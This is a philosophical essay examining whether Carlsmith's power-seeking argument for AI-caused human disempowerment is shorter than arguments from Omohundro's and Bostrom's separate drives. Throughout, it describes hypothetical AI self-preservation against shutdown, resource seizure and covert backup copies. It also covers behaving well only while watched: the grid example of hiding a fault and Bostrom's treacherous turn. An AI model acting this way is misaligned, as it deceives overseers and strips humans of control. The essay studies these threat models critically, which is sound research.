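# From AI power-seeking to human disempowerment: is the argument shorter than one from separate drives?

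## The two arguments and the terms they use

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, because those subgoals help with almost any goal. Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe even if nobody built it to do harm usually start from this thesis. Early versions of these arguments, from about 2008, listed several subgoals that an AI system would pursue, such as protecting itself, guarding its goals and gathering resources. Later versions, the best known from 2021, replaced the list with the single subgoal of seeking power.

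The later writers fear human disempowerment, the permanent and unintended loss of power by nearly all humans to AI systems. The new premise, "AI will seek power", looks like an improvement because it seems to lead to "humans will lose power" in one step, while "AI will protect itself" and "AI will gather resources" clearly need further premises. A system could guard its own off switch and otherwise leave people alone, or gather resources that nobody else was using.

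Summaries of the argument often cover the step from AI power-seeking to human disempowerment in a phrase. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, describes the worry in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) as one about agents "aiming to acquire power and in the process disempowering humanity". Much of the argument may depend on "in the process". Adam Bales devotes *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* to working out which empirical claims must hold for AI systems' gaining power to lead to humans' losing it. If there are several such claims, the argument may only look shorter than one from separate drives.

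### The lists of drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He used "drives" to mean tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a chess-playing robot. In the printed version, Omohundro (2008) wrote that unless its makers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. The robot has these aims because they help it play chess, although nobody gave them to it.

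Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk on the paper, that a system has a standing reason to improve itself, because more efficient algorithms will help it do better at its goal from then on. But a careless change might alter the goal too, and every later action would then serve the wrong goal. So the system also has reason to study its own workings and to state its goals exactly, which for Omohundro means using a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. He also expected such systems to make their preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards.

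Once the system has a clear utility function, it will protect that function from change. If an agent that loves books lets somebody change its goal to burning them, it will work against everything it used to want. The system will also protect itself, because a chess robot can't play chess after somebody turns it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this point, while very smart people continued to dispute it. Finally, the system will seek resources, because more space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. A goal such as winning at chess gives the system no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

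Four years after the paper came out, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave instrumental convergence its name and its standard form. Certain things, he argued, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed five, and kept to them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

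- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals as they are. An agent is more likely to serve its present goals later if it still has them later.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, whatever the decisions are for.
- Technological perfection. Better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
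- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, an agent can turn matter and energy to almost any use.

Bostrom hedged most of these. A program that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. He put less weight on consistent preferences than Omohundro did, because an agent with incoherent beliefs loses out mainly when someone exploits them, so it has no strong general reason to fix every inconsistency. He made a much stronger claim about resources. Even a system that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit to keep checking that it has made 32, as long as the checking doesn't require giving up anything it cares about.

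He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like the ones people feel. Most people in modern societies have good reason to fill out a tax return, for example, but nobody has a drive to do it. People still use the word as a short name for a convergent instrumental goal.

### Power in place of the list

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) grouped Bostrom's five goals under the single heading of power. By power he means, roughly, "the type of thing that helps a wide variety of agents" to pursue a wide variety of objectives in a given environment, such as money, computing capacity, energy, skilled labour and social influence. He suggests thinking of power in terms of options, because the more outcomes an agent can bring about, the more likely it is that one of them is an outcome it prefers.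 On this definition, the five goals are kinds of power that a system might seek rather than separate predictions, and Carlsmith presents them that way. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also speak of "power-seeking subgoals", but they add that the group is mixed and that a claim about one subgoal may be true even if a claim about another is false.

Carlsmith singled out power because a capable system that seeks it would work against the people trying to correct the system. Most failures of technology do passive damage. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. A system that does not seek power can do only the harm that its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power, so people have a much better chance of noticing the fault and fixing it in time.

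He treats the step from power-seeking to disempowerment as a separate premise, one of six in his argument. It states that the power-seeking will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost their power. He also doesn't see his version as a clean break from earlier ones. Some writers had suggested that the case for AI risk had drifted over the years, and he replied that for him its basic thrust had stayed much the same.

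The quick step from power to power over humans is easier to find in shorter statements of the argument. *Misalignment or misuse? (2025)* reports a high risk that a misaligned general AI "may disempower humanity", and gives instrumental convergence as the most common reason for believing this, with power and resources as the convergent goals. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung argues that disempowering humanity is itself useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so a misaligned AI will try to do it. His version doesn't need the step because it already counts human disempowerment among the convergent subgoals, but that is a stronger premise and requires its own support.

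### Goals and misalignment

Both arguments depend on the difference between final and instrumental goals. An agent has a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because of what it leads to. If a woman saves money to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and the savings are an instrumental one. Money is a plausible *convergent* goal because it would have served many other purposes equally well. Bales and colleagues give an AI example, in which a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing.

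Carlsmith uses "misaligned" narrowly, for behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Suppose a system trying to make money on the stock market loses some because it wrongly expected a share to rise. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system was trying to do what they wanted, so the fault lies in its competence. He compares this distinction to the difference between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way of tracing unintended behaviour to objectives rather than to other faults, and he relies on the intuitive distinction.

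Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour in which a system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. For example, a system might make secret backup copies of itself or mislead the people who monitor it.

### Validity, linking premises and begging the question

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, "Every shop in this street shuts on Sundays, and the bakery is a shop in this street, so the bakery shuts on Sundays" is valid even if half the shops there open on Sundays, because validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true.

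Much ordinary reasoning is not valid as stated because it leaves out a premise. For example, "It is raining, so the match is off" needs the further claim that rain stops matches at this ground. Such a claim is a linking premise. People leave linking premises unsaid because they seem too obvious to mention, and usually they are. But writing one down lets others check it, and they may find that it is false, for example because the ground has a roof.

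Thorstad distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. The first is that certain things would help agents with many different goals, and the second is that agents are likely to pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first without a premise about what else the agent cares about and how much. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument from separate drives and the argument from power-seeking both start from the claim that something is useful, so both need this premise, and it cannot by itself make one longer than the other.

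An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that nobody would have reason to accept unless they already accepted the conclusion. For example, "You can trust Tom, because he told me himself that he is honest" fails to persuade anyone who doubts Tom, because they would not take his word for it. An argument can beg the question and still be valid, so checking its validity will not reveal the problem. Short arguments deserve particular suspicion here. If "seeking power" meant "successfully taking power away from humans", a loss of human power would follow at once from AI power-seeking, but a reader who doubted the conclusion would have the same doubts about the premise.

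### The electrical grid

Each of these ideas can be applied to a simple example from Carlsmith, in which an AI system runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to send electricity to two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its objectives causes it to send electricity only to town A during particular sorts of storm. This behaviour is misaligned and may do serious harm in town B. But as described, the system does not try to gain power, for instance by hacking into more computing resources to work out better ways of supplying A, or to keep the power it already has, for instance by resisting people who want to end its influence over the grid.

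### The order of the test

Deciding whether the power premise shortens the argument takes four steps. The first must be to fix the conclusion, because the writers above did not all argue for the same one, and an argument may be shorter only because its conclusion is weaker. Omohundro concluded that AI systems will behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. Bostrom concluded that nobody can safely assume a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal would leave human interests alone. Carlsmith extended the argument to permanent human disempowerment and to the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically and lastingly reduces how good humanity's future can be.

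Once the conclusion is fixed, the next step is to write out the premises each argument needs, including linking premises, at the same level of detail for both. The level of detail matters because anyone can reduce five premises to one by joining them with "and" or by including them in the definition of a word. The step after that is to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and whether someone who doubted the conclusion could have some independent reason to accept them.

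Finally, an argument with fewer premises can be weaker if those premises have less support. Suppose a drive argument needs five premises, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it. The probability that all five are true is about 59 per cent (0.9^5). A power argument that needed only one premise, with a probability of 50 per cent, would be much shorter but would give less reason to believe its conclusion.

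## Whether disempowerment is itself the catastrophe

An argument that ends in human disempowerment needs fewer premises than one that goes on to human extinction. To get from disempowerment to extinction, the argument also needs the premise that the AI systems in control would kill everyone or ruin the conditions people need to survive. Adding this premise lowers the probability of the conclusion. If disempowerment had a probability of 20 per cent, and extinction followed in half of those cases, the probability of extinction by this route would be 10 per cent. So if a drive argument ended in extinction and a power argument ended in disempowerment, the power argument would have an advantage that came from its weaker conclusion rather than from its premise about power.

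Bales distinguishes disempowerment from extinction, though he thinks each makes the other more likely. People who care whether humanity survives currently make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and humans would lose that safeguard if they lost their influence. If humans died out, they would have no further influence unless they had left the AI systems a plan to carry out. Carlsmith treats extinction as only one way AI systems might disempower people. The systems might instead rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, so his argument doesn't have to show that anyone dies.

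### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three forms that disempowerment could take without extinction. One is *domination*, which is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but this power isn't domination if the players consent and the coach acts for their good. An AI system that forced people to work towards its own goals would dominate them. On some views, just having the ability to do this is domination. Bales focuses on cases where systems use this ability, because he thinks it fairly clear that very capable systems in charge of armies and economies would have it.

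*Incapacitation* means losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaningful things to do. AI systems could incapacitate people without giving them any orders, for example by taking nearly all the resources people live on.

*Disenfranchisement* is the loss of influence over the course of civilisation. In Bales's example, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth might live well and run their own affairs, but they would have no say in what happened in the rest of the galaxy. Even selfish AI systems might accept this arrangement if humans had very destructive weapons that could survive a first attack, because taking the Earth might not be worth the risk of retaliation.

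Carlsmith's fifth premise ends with AI systems "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". He wrote before Bales drew these distinctions, but disenfranchisement fits the premise best. Carlsmith cares about whether humans have been "left out", and people could be comfortable and free from orders while AI systems made every important decision without them. Domination or incapacitation would make the loss worse, but the premise doesn't require either. It also doesn't specify how much power people must lose, so it is unclear whether humans who kept the Earth but lost the galaxy would count as disempowered.

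### One system or many

Carlsmith thinks the danger is broader than a single AI system coming to rule the world, which discussions of AI risk sometimes assume is the main threat. He compares the human position to that of chimpanzees, which have very little power compared with humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. Many AI systems of similar ability could likewise compete and make deals with one another while humans lost their influence. He thinks the human position would be tenuous once almost all of the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and those systems drove most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

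The comparison shows how humans could be disempowered without a single ruler, but it is weak evidence that they will be. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, whereas people can shape many features of the AI systems they build. Greater intelligence also doesn't always bring control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice in general.

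Competition among AI systems might even help humans, because, as Bales notes, humans could ally with some systems against others. An argument that allows for many systems can drop the premise that one system gets far ahead of the rest, but it then needs the premise that humans won't be able to use the rivalry between systems to keep some power.

### From disempowerment to existential catastrophe

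Carlsmith's sixth and last premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He takes the term from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

Ord counts any new kinds of moral agent that people might create as part of humanity. If AI systems were such agents and built a splendid civilisation, its value would count, even if biological humans had no power in it. So disempowerment does not automatically qualify as an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith needs a separate claim about how good a future the AI systems would create.

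That claim is hard to judge because Ord leaves open how to measure potential, and Carlsmith finds problems with two obvious measures. If potential is the value of the best future still open, humanity might lose none of it in an AI takeover. The AI systems could still create an excellent future if they wanted to, even if they never would, just as Carlsmith could jump out of a window. If potential is instead the expected value of the future (the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability), then discovering that the universe is much smaller than people thought could count as an existential catastrophe, although nothing had happened to anyone. Carlsmith invites readers to use their own definition.

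He gives the sixth premise a probability of 95 per cent and admits that he hasn't thought about it very much. More thought could change his result a good deal. In 2021 his probabilities for the other five premises multiplied to about 5.4 per cent, and the sixth brought the total down only to about 5.1. A reader who gave the sixth premise 40 per cent would end up with about 2.2, less than half as much. (Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022.)

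Someone could avoid the premise that disempowerment is a catastrophe by stopping at disempowerment, but would then have given no reason to think the outcome bad. The premise can also be combined with another. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his argument with three premises instead of six, the last being that AI systems will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". His overall probability is still about 5 per cent.

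### Objections to the sixth premise

One reason to think AI successors might create a good future is that very intelligent minds might all come to want the same things because those things are objectively right. Carlsmith rejects this. He argues that if people program a system to try to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it won't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it learns what humans mean by "good". Another reason is that intelligent agents might find that cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith thinks this is harder to assess, but he wouldn't rely on it where the AI systems were much more powerful than humans and had little to gain from being nice to them. He adds that the atrocities committed by intelligent humans are not a comforting precedent.

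These replies don't cover every ground for optimism. Carlsmith mentions but doesn't pursue the possibilities that the AI systems might be conscious and happy, get what they want, or share some human values. None of these depends on all intelligent minds coming to agree. A civilisation of happy machines with odd goals might be worth a great deal on some views of value and almost nothing on others. Much of the doubt about the 95 per cent comes from this disagreement about value, which better forecasts of AI behaviour would not resolve.

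Another objection is that humans have no standing right to rule. Carlsmith largely agrees. He thinks sophisticated AI systems may matter morally and may eventually have just claims to political rights, and that sharing power with them may turn out to be the right path. This is why he limits the premise to *unintentional* disempowerment. He wants people to keep control until they understand the choice well enough to make it wisely, rather than have AI systems force the outcome on them.

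But whether people chose an outcome doesn't determine how good it is. A handover that nobody intended might still go well, so the lack of a choice can't by itself make disempowerment a catastrophe on Ord's definition. It is at most a reason to expect a worse future, because nobody will have checked what sort of systems were taking over.

Bales points out that if humans came to share a society with AI systems that had moral status and greatly outnumbered them, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the influence. It wouldn't follow that people ought to create such a society in the first place. Bales also notes that it matters which humans lose control, since the fall of a cruel dictator differs from the loss of democratic government.

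Finally, humans might share power with misaligned systems rather than lose it. Carlsmith imagines a system that has made so many backup copies of itself that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every computer. People might decide to live with it, perhaps by confining it to some limited domain. He accepts that people would then keep some power, but doubts that the arrangement would last. A system with long-term goals that had already taken power against people's wishes would have reason to take more, and leaving it in place would give it chances to do so.

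That reply works less well where something holds the AI systems back, as the threat of retaliation does in Bales's galaxy example. Bales leaves open whether a stable and flourishing Earth would be enough in that case. If morality demands that people use vast resources to do as much good as possible, humans who lost the galaxy would have lost almost everything they could have achieved, unless the AI systems used it well. But if a good civilisation on one planet is enough, it is hard to call the outcome a catastrophe.

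### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could permanently lose their influence even if such power-seeking isn't central. They start by claiming that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present. People steer these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but the paper puts more weight on the fact that none of them can run without human work and thought. In the United States, for example, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

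Suppose AI systems come to do most work better and more cheaply than people. Firms that keep human workers and managers then lose business to firms that don't. Wages shrink, and people who earn less matter less as customers. Governments begin to raise revenue from AI profits rather than citizens' wages, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

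People could try to use one part of society to repair another, but this might only move the problem. For instance, if the state supported everyone out of taxes on AI, people would have an income, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of that money lobbying against restrictions.

No AI system has to seek power in this story. Disempowerment could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", even while each system did exactly the job its operators gave it. On Carlsmith's definition, such systems need not be misaligned. The outcome can still be unintentional in the sense he cares about, because nobody has to choose it, even though people choose every step towards it.

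Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe version of disempowerment, which roughly match two of Bales's forms. In *relative* disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic influence falls towards zero, which is disenfranchisement without incapacitation. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, which is incapacitation. Kulveit and colleagues think the absolute version could plausibly end in extinction, but they call even the relative version an enormous loss of human potential. That judgement needs the same support as Carlsmith's sixth premise, because the loss to humans might not be a loss overall if the AI-run economy produced something of great value.

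*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a distinct kind of risk. It classes the scenario as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. This separates the scenario from a takeover, but it adds no evidence that the scenario will happen.

One objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They show society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they used them. He thinks organised resistance and open conflict could slow the process, reverse it or send it in an unexpected direction.

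Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and suggest several ways to strengthen human influence. But they expect people who resist to lose out to people who don't, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI to fall behind its rivals. So the dispute is about whether competition would defeat organised opposition. Jedlička calls his historical comparisons mainly heuristic, and they can't show that opposition would win this time. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that could produce disempowerment but haven't measured their strength.

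They do quote an estimate from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI, in a way that leads to extinction, at 50 per cent. He thought this would most likely begin in the 2030s. His number is about ten times Carlsmith's 2021 estimate for catastrophe from power-seeking by 2070, but the ratio means little because both numbers are personal judgements about different outcomes over different periods.

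### People who use AI to seize power

A group of humans might also use AI systems to take power for themselves, a possibility that Bales mentions and sets aside. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives one reason AI might make this easier. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, the ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Better surveillance might also let the state stop protests before they began.

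In this case, AI systems might do exactly what their owners intended, so again misaligned power-seeking isn't required. Nearly everyone would lose power, perhaps for good, but to other people. Bales wouldn't count this as disenfranchisement of humanity, because he treats even a single dictator's whims as human influence over civilisation. It wouldn't be unintentional either, since the new rulers would have planned it. But it could still be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, if the rulers closed off most of the good futures that had been possible.

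Humans could therefore lose their power, or the future could go permanently wrong, without AI systems seeking power. This doesn't refute Carlsmith, who says he is examining only one version of the worry. But evidence against AI power-seeking would not show that humans were safe, and his estimate can't be treated as an estimate of the total risk.

It also weakens one reason for treating power-seeking as the central route. Carlsmith singled out power-seeking because systems that seek power would resist correction, but firms and governments that profited from handing work to AI might resist correction too. The routes may also combine. The case for AI takeover, as Bales sets it out, includes the claim that humans will voluntarily hand a great deal of power to AI systems. If they hand over more of it for ordinary commercial reasons, a power-seeking system would have less left to take.

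The most suitable conclusion for both the drive argument and the power argument is that nearly all humans unintentionally and permanently lose their influence over civilisation to AI systems, because of what those systems do in pursuit of their own goals. This excludes gradual disempowerment and human power grabs, which neither argument was meant to establish. It also excludes existential catastrophe. Either argument would need Carlsmith's sixth premise to reach that stronger conclusion, so adding it doesn't affect which argument is shorter.

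## What each separate drive needs before it reaches disempowerment

None of the drives that Omohundro and Bostrom listed mentions humans, so each needs further premises before it leads to disempowerment. All the arguments below assume that people have built capable AI systems with goals of their own, and that nobody intended those systems to take control. An argument from power-seeking needs the same assumptions, so leaving them out of the lists of premises shortens both kinds of argument equally.

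### Self-preservation

Writers often move very quickly from self-preservation to a worldwide threat. An article in Scientific American, for example, describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might get in its way. The next sentence warns of "a kind of global chess match" against very determined machines. Written out in full, the argument is much longer:

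1. Staying in operation would help an AI system achieve its goal.
2. The system takes whatever course serves that goal best, because it cares about nothing else enough to hold back.
3. Humans will try to switch the system off.
4. Depriving those humans of their influence serves the goal better than complying, hiding or making copies.
5. The threat comes from nearly all humans.
6. The threat lasts as long as humans could regain their influence, so the system must deprive them of it for good.
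7. The system is able to do this.
8. Therefore, nearly all humans permanently lose their influence over civilisation to the system.

Few people dispute that staying in operation usually helps an AI achieve its goal, but there are exceptions. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes an AI that expects its programmers to replace it with another that has a similar goal. It may have little reason to avoid being shut down, because its replacement will carry on the work. It might even break down in a reassuring way so that the engineers trust the next system more.

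The premise that nothing else holds the system back is harder to defend. It may be true of a robot that cares only about chess, but a system with several goals might value obedience to its operators more than a few extra games. The system must also be able to consider actions outside its task. A program that chooses only among legal chess moves can't choose to guard its plug, even if doing so would win it more games. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, takes Omohundro to be claiming that the goal always justifies the means for AI systems "of the kind we already have", which would be false of such a program.

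Humans will probably try to switch a system off if it does obvious damage, but they might not if it works well or if they have come to rely on it. Omohundro made this step conditional in a 2014 passage quoted in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014). He wrote that if a chess robot believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will have reason to adopt the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist". That gives the robot a reason to defend itself permanently, but only against one person.

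Even a system that expects an attempt to switch it off may have better options than fighting. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, argues that systems will protect themselves by making copies and spreading them out, because losing any one copy then matters less. The post adds that each copy will usually still want to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. So copying reduces the reason to fight but doesn't remove it.

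The premise that nearly all humans are a threat has the least support. Only a few people, such as its owner, its maker and perhaps the police, can switch off a particular robot. A defender of the premise could reply that more people become threats once the system resists. If it locks out its owner, the police may come, and if it defeats the police, governments may get involved. Anyone able to cut off its electricity or build a rival system could then be a danger to it. This is reasonable if the system keeps winning, but a system that expected the conflict to spread would also have more reason to avoid starting it.

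Finally, the defence has to last forever. A robot whose only goal is to win a match tomorrow doesn't need protection after that. The argument therefore works best for systems whose goals extend far into the future.

### Resource acquisition

The resource argument doesn't require anyone to threaten the system. Humans could lose their influence because they were using something the system wanted:

1. More resources would help an AI system achieve its goal.
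2. The system takes whatever course serves that goal best, because it cares about nothing else enough to hold back.
3. The resources it could use include those that humans depend on for their influence.
4. Taking these resources serves the goal better than trading for them, producing them or looking elsewhere.
5. The system's appetite does not run out before it has taken most of them.
6. The system is able to take them throughout the world.
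7. Humans can never get them back or regain their influence without them.
8. Therefore, nearly all humans permanently lose their influence over civilisation to the system.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that warns about superintelligence, compares an AI's subgoals to refuelling a car. Drivers have different destinations, but almost all need to stop for fuel. The comparison supports the claim that agents with different goals will seek the same resources. It doesn't support the later steps in the argument, because drivers pay for their fuel and stop when the tank is full.

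The page argues that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. Indifference makes it more likely that nothing will hold the system back from seizing resources, but it doesn't make seizing them the best option. Weak systems will often do better by buying what they need, so whether indifference leads a system to seize resources depends on how strong it is.

The drive to acquire resources can also have limits. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper on whether a wide range of goals really do call for the same means, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk. At the other extreme, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a system trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous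 unsolved problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build computers for the search. The two systems could be equally intelligent, but they differ in how much their goals benefit from more resources and how soon they need results.

Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips in Bostrom's example, can seek unlimited resources if they are easy enough to acquire. He expected acquiring them to become much easier as technology improved, particularly once self-copying spacecraft could gather matter from other star systems. But he accepted that acquiring more might not be worthwhile for agents without such technology, or for agents competing with others of similar power.

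### The electrical grid with both drives

In Carlsmith's grid example, the system wrongly favours town A over town B during certain storms but does not seek power. Suppose instead that it has both drives, and that engineers plan to replace it after town B loses electricity.

If the system cooperates, there might be a 10 per cent chance that its replacement also favours town A. If it supplies both towns whenever engineers are watching, it might have a 60 per cent chance of escaping replacement and favouring A in later storms. It could also lock the engineers out, which would be certain to get it what it wanted if it worked and would get it nothing if it failed. That would be the best choice only if it had more than a 60 per cent chance of working. A system that controls one regional grid would hardly have that chance against a country's engineers, police and army, so it would do better to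 hide the fault.

Even if the system did lock the engineers out, most of the argument would still be missing. People in other countries would pose no threat to town A's supply and would lose nothing. Humanity would be disempowered only if the dispute spread until the system was fighting nearly everyone, and the system kept winning.

The resource argument starts more easily, because town B depends on the electricity that the system diverts. Taking the electricity may also be the best way to get it, since nobody can build a power station during a storm. But town A can use only a limited amount. After that, the system's only reason to take more is to make the supply more reliable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that A loses power in a storm, and that each backup generator independently fails one time in ten. One backup cuts the chance of a blackout to 1 per cent and a second cuts it to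 0.1 per cent. A sixth would cut it by less than one in a million. The benefit never reaches zero, so a system that paid nothing for generators could keep adding them forever, but one that placed even a small value on the money, or on the people it took the generators from, would soon stop.

### Goal integrity, self-improvement and technology

The argument from goal integrity is nearly the same as the one from self-preservation, except that humans are trying to change the system's goals rather than switch it off. It still has to show that fighting would serve the system better than hiding, and that the threat comes from nearly everyone and never ends. But it covers some systems that the self-preservation argument misses. An AI that didn't mind being replaced by one with the same goal would still have a reason to stop people from giving the replacement a different goal.

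However, a system might sometimes have reason to change its own goals. Omohundro lists three cases, which he considers unusual. In one, an agent adds a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at its own expense, and reveals this desire to deter attacks. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent that could prove it now valued keeping its promises might get deals that others would otherwise refuse. A system could therefore protect most of what it wanted by binding itself to cooperate with humans, which would remove the need to subdue them.

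Self-improvement harms nobody by itself, as when a chess program finds a faster algorithm. It leads to disempowerment only if the system improves itself with resources that humans need or uses its new abilities against them, so this drive depends on one of the two arguments above. Omohundro expects a system to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If its makers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, for example, it might build another program to do the work. But Bales and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI may avoid improving itself because it can't be sure it can control the goals of its improved successor. If he is right, goal integrity could work against self-improvement.

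Better technology also threatens people only through its uses. Bostrom points out that new technology has drawbacks, including the work of learning to use it and fitting it in with what the agent already has. Both drives contribute mainly by making the system more capable. This supports the premises about what a system can do, which the arguments from self-preservation and resources both need.

### Omohundro's route from chess to harm

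Omohundro reaches harm in fewer steps by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. On this definition, the system will do whatever would help it most.

Omohundro doesn't expect every system to fit this description from the start. His argument relies on the expected utility theorem. As he summarises it, an agent must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it so that it loses resources and gains nothing in return. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A system that could examine and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness, so Omohundro expects it to behave more and more like an expected utility maximiser.

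The chess robot then wants more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro thinks it will steal to get them and behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". But the theorem does not imply that the robot will steal. A robot with consistent preferences can still dislike theft, and one that cares only about chess will steal only if it expects to gain more by stealing than by earning the money.

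Omohundro's argument also stops at harm. He doesn't claim that the robot would defeat everyone who objects, or that its victims would include nearly all humans. He doesn't need these premises, because he concludes that people must design such systems very carefully, for instance by building human values into them, and a robot that stole from a few people would be reason enough for that. The missing premises matter only when someone cites his drives as if they led to disempowerment.

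### Bostrom's argument for catastrophe as the default

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplies most of the missing premises, some of which his earlier work had left unstated. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) identified two theses that Bostrom defended openly in his earlier article on the subject and a third that he relied on without stating. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reconstructed the book's argument as three theses and a further premise about humans.

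One thesis is that the first superintelligence could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that any attempt to stop it would fail. It could then become a "singleton", an agent that has no serious rivals and can set policy for the whole world. Another is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence therefore need not be kind or wise, and might want nothing except paperclips. The last thesis is instrumental convergence, and the subgoal that matters most here is acquiring resources without limit. Bostrom adds that humans are made of useful resources, such as atoms, and depend on many more to survive.

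Together, these claims give nearly everything the resource argument needs. Humans depend on the resources the system wants, and the system always wants more. A decisive strategic advantage lets it take resources throughout the world, and makes it much less likely to need trade or to lose what it has taken. Several steps of the argument therefore depend on the system gaining this advantage, and anyone who doubts that a single system could get so far ahead will doubt most of the argument.

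*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a map of the book's premises by the philosopher Gregor Betz, includes the premise that a superintelligence has the means to bring "any resources on earth, including humans, under its control". Given that premise, the only remaining step is to show that the system would use those means.

The orthogonality thesis is only that a very intelligent system *could* have goals that leave no room for humans, not that it will. The reconstruction in Philosophical Disquisitions is similarly cautious. The first superintelligence "may" be able to shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike a human's, and "would likely" have reason to acquire resources without limit. So it could have the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction. Suppose "may" means 50 per cent, "could easily" 70 per cent and "would likely" 80 per cent, each given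 the ones before. The chance that all three are true is then 28 per cent. This would be alarming, but it would not make catastrophe the default outcome, which usually means what will happen unless somebody prevents it.

One objection is that engineers would test the system in a closed environment and would not release it if it seemed dangerous. Bostrom replies that friendly and unfriendly systems both have reason to behave well during tests, because both have the goal of being released. An unfriendly system would show its real aims only once people were too weak to stop it, a change he calls the *treacherous turn*.

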